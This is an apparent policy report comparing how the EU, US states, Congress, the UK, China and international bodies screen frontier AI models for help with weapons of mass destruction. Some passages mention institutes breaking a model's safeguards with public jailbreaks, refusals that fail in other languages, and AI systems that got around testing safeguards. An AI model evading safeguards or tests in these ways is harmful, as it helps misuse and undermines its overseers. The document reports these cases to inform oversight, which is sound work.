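The companies and the administration met on 3 December to agree on dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

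The White House statement says the technical controls are to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a longer extract that includes biosecurity among the areas to monitor, but for the same purpose. A company could satisfy that aim with a model that never leaves its test environment but explains virology to anyone who asks. The audits will not amount to weapons screening unless the auditors also examine what users can get from a model.

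Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force. In mid-October it told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton said the task force was considering making such reports mandatory, and that it has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. They are therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

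Incident reports would help screeners find out which safeguards fail, but they cannot replace testing, because the first reportable incident involving a biological weapon might be an attack.

### State laws

California has the most developed American law on the subject. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

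Under California's law, catastrophic risks include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition incorporates the idea of uplift by excluding information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But no state official tests the model or approves its release. A bad result in the risk assessment blocks the release only if the company's own framework requires it. If the company ignores its framework, the state can recover at most $1 million per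 violation, about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

Even a modest law can be useful if it makes companies make public commitments. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same model, including on CBRN weapons. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part of the bill most like screening, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. Illinois legislators have also considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

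### Bills that would make federal screening compulsory

Members of Congress have proposed compulsory tests since at least 2024. In December of that year, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which dealt with weapons more directly than most later bills. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models' safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse before release, with the power to block models whose safeguards were inadequate. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

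Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons agency that helped Anthropic build its classifier. The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part in the programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. However, models would not have to pass the tests to be released. The department would propose permanent rules to Congress later.

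A year after introducing the bill, the two senators were still pressing for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). No vote is known to have followed. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, along with all other bills the current Congress has not passed.

Three newer proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues describe. They differ over who does the testing:

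- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and a model would have to meet standards set by the government.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release, but independent organisations would do the testing.
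- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards.

SAFE comes closest of the three to full screening, and it covers the months before release that the EU's rules may miss. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Whether a model would fail just for helping with weapons would depend on standards nobody has written yet.

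The earlier FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, already included emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That standard is hard to meet for weapons help, because a test may show that a model would make an attack easier without any sign that someone is planning one. A company's lawyers would then argue that the risk was not imminent.

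Under another proposal, which Senate leaders discussed in September, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, send government auditors to test their products, and seek to block unsafe models, with a right of appeal to the federal courts. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws.

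The November elections improved the prospects for compulsory testing, but a bill would probably still need Republican votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Trump has said existing powers are adequate, which suggests he would veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives as well as every Democrat. A federal screening law before 2029 therefore probably depends on Trump changing his mind, perhaps in response to an incident.

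### The United Kingdom and China

UK law does not require developers to submit their models to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests for chemical and biological misuse, among other dangers, under voluntary arrangements with companies. If a company refused access or ignored a bad result, the institute could not fine it or stop the release. In July 2024 the government promised to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill to impose them.

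China has stronger powers over AI products, but less is known about how it uses them to address weapons risks. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must undergo a security assessment and register if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Regulators can order a company to correct faults or suspend its service. The published standard for these assessments concentrates on political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights, rather than on whether a model helps a novice culture a virus.

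A separate document covers weapons: the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025. It warns that models' training material includes the theory of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremists or terrorists could acquire this knowledge and defeat existing controls. The first version, from 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. The framework is guidance, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

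Some Chinese researchers test for these dangers, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published evaluations of biological and chemical risks. But no Chinese regulator is known to require an uplift test, set a pass mark or publish a result. Officials may be requiring tests and setting pass marks in private, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust a Chinese registration could not tell.

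### The gaps between the rules

The table compares the rules that are in force or about to take effect. The American federal row covers voluntary programmes because none of the screening bills has become law.

| | Who is covered | Weapons named | Who tests | Can a bad result block release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | CBRN | Developer, normally with outside evaluators under the code; the AI Office can run its own tests | Yes, if the Commission acts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
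| California (SB 53) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | CBRN | Developer | Only under the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Much as in California | CBRN | Developer | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal government | Companies that volunteer | Biological and chemical | CAISI; company auditors under the Accord | No formal power | None |
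| United Kingdom | Companies that volunteer | None in law; the institute tests for chemical and biological misuse | UK AI Security Institute | No | None |
| China | Public generative AI services | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile, in guidance only | Mainly the company, with regulators' checks | Yes in principle; not known to happen over weapons | Suspension of the service |

Countries setting up a common regime would first have to agree on which models to test. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but is too small for California's law. The American executive order uses hacking ability, and China's registration rules depend on whether the public can use the service. None of these criteria measures how much a model could help with weapons of mass destruction. A sensible compromise would use computing power to decide which models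 must take a cheap first test, and the result to decide which must take an expensive one.

The lists of weapons differ less, at least for biological and chemical weapons. None includes high-yield explosives. Nuclear weapons are easy to name in a law, but the EU's AI Office would need help from a nuclear-armed state to check a model's answers about them.

Agreeing on what counts as failure would be harder. The EU's code and California's law both let the company choose its own threshold, and the American and British institutes have no legal threshold to apply. Members could not accept each other's certificates under these rules, because a pass might mean only that a developer had met its own standard. They would need at least one shared test, a shared minimum standard for passing it, and someone other than the developer to confirm the result before release or extensive internal use.

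Penalties would also have to be more similar. For the same reckless release, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion might risk €600 million in the EU, $1 million in California and nothing in Britain. If the EU enforced its rules strictly, a company could launch elsewhere first, and any help the model gave with weapons would be available in the meantime.

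## What do governments already test together?

Governments have tested AI models together since 2024, but rarely for help with weapons. In the clearest cases, the American and British AI institutes tested models' biological abilities with the developers' permission. A wider network of institutes has run three joint exercises on other subjects. No government has promised its partners to hold back a model that does badly in testing. In September 2026, a request from the White House put Britain's access to new American models in doubt.

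### What states promised at Bletchley and Seoul

At the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint declaration with the EU. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology but names no weapon. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI and accepted that national approaches may differ. *Countries at UK summit vow to tackle AI's 'catastrophic' risks* (Lawless, 2023) called the agreement an achievement but noted that it was light on details and proposed no way to regulate AI development.

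The next day, a smaller group without China went further on testing. It consisted of ten states, the EU and the leading Western developers. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They also planned to share the results, if they could do so safely, with other countries where the models would be used.

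Under this plan, the developer's home state arranges the test and other governments rely on the information it shares. This is sensible in one respect, because the home state has the most legal power over the company. But most of the leading developers present were American, so the other governments were agreeing to depend heavily on the United States. The statement preserves their right to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory, but gives them no means of obtaining a model that the home state or the company wants to withhold.

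The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a text that addresses weapons. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The statement also covers help with delivering such weapons and refers to the two weapons conventions and Resolution 1540, but it does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons. China attended in person but did not sign.

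The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which these risks would become severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the following summit, in France. The UK government's press release that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this more firmly as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers had committed only to trying to write proposals. Those proposals would have bound nobody until governments adopted them.

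No such threshold was ready when the Paris summit opened in February 2025, and none is known to have appeared since. The summit's main statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and the UK declined to sign even that. A new American administration had taken office three weeks earlier, and Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Besides these political obstacles, governments in 2024 had very little evidence on which to base a shared threshold.

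At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks. Thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's "High" are therefore the closest to what the ministers had in mind, although they are not shared.

### The network of AI institutes

The Seoul summit had more success with institutions. In a separate declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaders supported creating AI safety institutes and networks between them. The institutes held their first joint meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

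In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the title used in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), a press release from Britain's technology ministry. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new title describes the network's work fairly well, because its members compare ways of measuring what AI systems do and have no authority to demand a model, approve its release or certify a result.

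The first joint exercise was a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it should have relied on a supplied text. The main lesson was that seemingly minor differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the score.

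In the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the AI model that graded the answers, which is why human reviewers checked its work.

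The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The institutes ran public benchmark tasks on both open-weight and closed models, partly in languages other than English. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests properly, not to rank the models.

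None of the three exercises covered CBRN uplift. The most likely reason is secrecy, because a government would hesitate to circulate weapons questions among ten members with different security rules. Open-weight models and public benchmarks avoid this problem because anyone can already see them.

Some of these lessons still apply to weapons screening. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu, a certificate based only on English tests would mislead every member with Telugu speakers. And if two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model, members would need to agree on the exact procedure before recognising one another's results. Common software would help, and several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach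 Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that at the institutes' July meeting the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

### How the British and Americans test a model before release

Most joint work on AI help with weapons has been between two governments. In April 2024 the American and British institutes signed a memorandum in which they planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and agreed to explore staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. The memorandum gave neither institute a right of access to any company's unreleased models, so each had to arrange access with the developers.

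Late that year the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and then on OpenAI's o1. Both rounds covered biology, along with hacking and software development. The institutes also tried to get past the Claude model's safeguards, and the American team succeeded in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

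Both models were on sale before the institutes published their reports. The developers had received results earlier and could act on them, but neither government could have delayed a release. A developer may well strengthen its safeguards after an institute defeats them. If it does not, the institute can complain, publish what its agreement allows, or warn other parts of government.

The testers have sometimes had much deeper access than ordinary customers. In 2025 OpenAI gave British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, along with models that lacked the usual refusals. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which it fixed. Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to its filters. This is the closest existing practice to the safeguard tests a screening regime would need, and it may work partly because it is voluntary.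 A company is more likely to share an unfinished safeguard with someone who will help fix it than with an official who could use the result to block a product.

That access comes with confidentiality. In 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, declined to name the models the institute was evaluating, citing commercial sensitivity. The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI* reported that she did say the UK would share information about the tests and their results with Canada. The developer and the testing government therefore see the results first, then perhaps a close ally, and the public last. The Bletchley plan was to inform every country where a model would be used, but this is not known to have become routine.

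The two institutes are also badly matched. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but its institute is better funded. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by La Nación. The Trump administration recently renamed the centre from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

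The same report, from November 2026, describes a centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think the closer connection could bring the centre more attention and money. If the centre publishes nothing, allies can learn what American tests found only when Washington chooses to tell them.

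### Washington's request and its reversal

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations on 1 September 2026 without letting the UK institute test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this had never happened with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

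On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's account of the report, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

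The US government was asking only to test first, which would delay the British tests rather than cancel them. But even a short delay can defeat the purpose of a pre-release test, because an institute that waits a few weeks may receive a model that customers are already using or that the developer is about to replace.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives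 with King Charles III. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The practical gap was probably longer, since forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal. However, nobody has shown that Anthropic withheld that model because of the White House's request, and the British government never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

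A request from the White House to two companies was apparently enough, without a new law or formal order. Stronger measures were also available, since the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The stated reason was cybersecurity, but withholding a model from the institute also prevents it from testing whether the model helps with biological and chemical weapons, so an ally could lose its weapons tests over an unrelated dispute.

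The quick reversal is some evidence to the contrary. Britain had something to offer, since its institute is far better funded than the American one and its findings help American companies fix their products. But the terms are not public, and it is unclear whether Washington gave up its claim to test first or only agreed to move faster. Narayan himself said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

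A British law requiring tests before release would only partly solve this. It could bar an untested model from the UK market, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. To guarantee access to such a model, Britain would need the US government to commit to letting the developer share it, preferably with a deadline for any American review. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and research on emerging threats. That would keep the institute useful if access were interrupted again, but even with better methods it could not determine what a model can do without access to it.

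### Canada, the Five Eyes and the G20

Britain has meanwhile been signing agreements with countries in the same position. On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, it renewed a partnership with Canada that dates from May 2024. The original announcement, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, was mainly about research, with secondments and shared computing resources. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) focuses more on exchanging information about the risks and abilities of frontier models, and it recommits the two countries' institutes to working together.

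In the full text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the governments commit to regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, but only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. This is a small step towards mutual recognition of practices, but neither country agrees to accept the other's conclusions about a model.

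The addition most relevant to weapons is that the two governments will share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", meaning the intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. These countries already exchange classified material, so a British tester could in principle tell Canadian officials exactly how a model had helped with a pathogen, details that no public report could include. However, the text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the governments have not announced any such exchange.

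Six of the network's ten founding members are outside the Five Eyes: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. If an arrangement relied on this channel, they would have to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence. The UK can also share only what it has, so when an American developer withholds a model from the UK government, the partnership gives Canada no other way to get the results.

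Other agreements are looser. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, commits ministers to "explore" cooperation that includes sharing best practices on testing. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports that Britain and Germany have agreed to work more closely on research, testing and international standards. Under a memorandum with Canada, the Australian government expects to exchange evaluation methods and tools through the two countries' institutes. These agreements may produce more skilled testers and more similar methods, but none is known to give a government access to an American model.

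Canada has also tried to gather a larger group. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. The text of the UK–Canada partnership mentions both events but does not list the ministers who attended the meeting or any decisions they made.

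Britain's next opportunity is its 2027 G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda. In early December he called for independent experts to be able to test the most advanced models, for developers to be open about the risks they find, and for limits on who can access the most dangerous capabilities, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report on Carney's response (2026). He has also asked the UK institute to work with industry on new international standards and to offer its expertise to other countries. Carney welcomed the plan.

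The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the governments with authority over most frontier developers. But it works by consensus, and its communiqués are not binding. When Burnham proposed a single set of global principles and standards in September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Washington might accept a measure as modest as a shared method for testing biological risks, but it would be much less likely to accept a duty to submit models for testing.

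## What international regimes have been proposed?

No known published treaty draft deals specifically with AI help for weapons of mass destruction. Existing proposals are broader, and most treat these weapons as one danger alongside hacking and loss of human control over AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a coalition of democracies that tests models and keeps advanced chips from its adversaries. Leaders from 20 countries have called for a UN institution. A group of academics has suggested certifying each country's regulation, and a research institute has drafted an agreement that would stop anyone from training more powerful models. None of these has become law. In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that promises a common way of evaluating models but sets no penalties.

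### A coalition of democracies

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, proposes a testing law intended for the United States and, separately, a foreign policy for democracies.

Amodei models his proposed testing law on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve a type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would then decide whether to block or reverse a release. Amodei wants to limit this power to the four dangers and protect companies against political favouritism.

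Biological weapons are the only CBRNE weapons on his list. He says in a footnote that they are especially worrying because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. He does not explain why he leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. A country that adopted his list unchanged would test for less than the EU's code already covers.

The foreign policy is much wider. Coalition members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on AI risks so that companies faced compatible standards and regulators could learn from each other. Their police and intelligence services would work together against terrorists trying to build biological weapons with AI. Members would also defend one another militarily, reject AI-powered repression, and cooperate on trade, drug approvals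 and unemployment. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they became willing to meet its standards, ideally until every country had joined.

This approach is attractive because its members would have something to withhold from countries that stayed out. A few democracies make nearly all of the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. They could begin without waiting for a consensus at the UN, and a country that joined would gain access to this technology at once. Under a treaty that only required testing, a new member would take on obligations and get nothing in return except the hope that others would accept them too.

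But the penalty depends little on whether a country tests its models. Amodei writes in one place of denying the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another of denying it to adversaries. Under the first version, Indonesia would lose access to chips if it stayed out, even if its companies tested every model they made. Under the second, it could stay out, ignore the tests and keep its access to chips, provided it remained on good terms with the members. Neither version gives an Indonesian developer much reason to submit a model. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, so the coalition could hardly threaten China with that penalty. It would have to offer to lift the restrictions in return for testing.

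The design has a similar gap inside the coalition, because each member would keep full authority over its own affairs and Amodei doesn't say what the others should do if one of them approves a dangerous model from its own national champion. Making access to chips conditional on having and enforcing an adequate testing law could repair the design. It would also make his coalition more like the certification scheme described below, and some countries he regards as adversaries might then qualify.

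Part of the foreign policy already exists. The United States launched Pax Silica in 2025 to build secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical raw materials and to protect sensitive technologies, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. These aims resemble the supply-chain half of Amodei's coalition, but the initiative lacks his testing law. States evidently found it easier to cooperate over chips than over tests, which is a reason to doubt that the testing half would follow by itself.

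### A UN institution

Norway also backs a nearly opposite proposal. On 21 September 2026 its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal at the UN, open to leaders of every country. The official version, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), listed 22 signatories that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also reported France's absence.

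The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
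- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and look into founding a global body that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when models cross "capability thresholds".

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call sets no thresholds, creates no agency and establishes no compulsory testing regime. The Call addresses its request for mandatory testing to companies, which cannot impose legal duties on themselves. Governments would presumably have to pass the laws, but the signatories do not promise to do so. They do not mention weapons either. Their examples of recent danger are AI systems that got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broke into real computer systems. "Capability thresholds" could easily include help with biological weapons, but someone would have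 to propose and define that threshold.

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests inspectors with a right of entry, which would go beyond the text. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call and urged states to explore the idea, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

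A great advantage of a UN institution over a club of chip producers is that it could include countries with no AI industry. Someone could release a pathogen in one of these countries, and it could spread across the borders of any coalition. Kenya and South Africa have as much reason as Germany to know whether a model makes such an attack easier, but under Amodei's plan they might have to accept a military alliance to find out. The Call also advocates spreading the ability to test models, which would help countries whose languages and users the American and British institutes know little about.

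The weak point is that when a model crosses a threshold, the institution would respond by calling a meeting. For example, a developer's tests might show in March that its new model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and the institution might invite governments to discuss the result in April. By then the developer may have released the model and started on its successor, unless governments had agreed beforehand that a release must wait for the meeting.

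Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach. He argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the delay, but the American laws he has in mind deal with break-ins, so they would not apply to a chatbot that explains virology to a paying customer. The EU's AI Act does apply, and the European Commission, whose president signed the Call, can enforce it without preventing anyone from negotiating at the UN.

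Two days after the launch, the Security Council held a meeting on AI, at which Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke about the risks. The Council can bind every UN member without a new treaty, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540. In principle, it could pass a similar resolution requiring states to have frontier models tested for whether they can help with weapons of mass destruction, which would be far quicker than founding an institution. But the United States or China could veto it, and no such resolution is known to be under discussion.

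### The Paris Call

The most recent text has a narrower membership and is more specific about weapons. President Emmanuel Macron gathered leaders and AI executives in Paris on 9 November 2026, where they signed it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as a follow-up to several earlier efforts, including the Call for Control. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and the signatures. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already backed the Call for Control in September, but France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not. The American treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States did not sign.

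Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the nine companies that signed. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI, although those three had joined the White House Accord six weeks earlier.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains". This is firmer than the promise ministers made in Seoul, and it adds nuclear and radiological weapons. The framework would build on the work of the network of AI institutes. If the signatories carry it out, they will have the shared test that national laws now lack.

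The commitments on individual developers are weaker. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but Britain has no binding standard for developers, so for now the promise adds nothing there. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which gives a reluctant company wide discretion over how much to cooperate. They promise to keep mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use.

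Governments and developers would share the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a public collection. For weapons tests, these may be little more than the test's name and whether the model passed, because governments would want to keep the dangerous details secret. The promised alert system covers serious cyber incidents, loss of control and other early signs of serious harm. A user's attempt to make a weapon with a model would have to count as one of these other signs.

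Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. The complaint is fair, because the closest the declaration comes to a penalty is governments' recognition that their laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A company that expected to pay for an attack carried out with its model would have a strong motive to test. But courts would first have to decide how much the model contributed, so they would face the same uplift problem after a deadly attack.

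### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes the clearest penalties. An International AI Organization would inspect how countries regulate AI and certify those whose rules and enforcement met the international standard. It would not certify companies or their models. Members would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Trager and colleagues took the idea from bodies that already set standards for states in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

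The proposal does not include a standard on weapons help, but it is possible to infer how one would work. The organisation would first agree on minimum requirements for members' laws. Each law might have to require a CBRN test for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, before release and before extensive internal use. It would also have to create a regulator that could stop the release. Because members would rely on each other's decisions, the organisation would have to set both the test and the pass mark. Otherwise a country could meet the standard with a law that lets each company choose its own threshold, as the EU's code and California's law do now.

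Inspectors would then visit each country, read its law, interview the regulator's staff and examine the regulator's files. A developer in a certified country would deal only with its own regulator. If that regulator approved a model, the developer could sell it in every other member state without another test. If the developer released a model that had failed, the regulator would be expected to punish it under domestic law. The matter would become international only if the regulator did nothing, and the country would then risk losing its certificate.

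This approach could suit weapons tests because the test questions and the model's answers could stay in the country where the developer is based. Inspectors could check whether the regulator had a competent team and used the agreed procedure without seeing a method for growing a pathogen. For nuclear weapons, however, most members would need to bring in a tester from a nuclear-armed state, and the developer would have to let foreign officials question its model.

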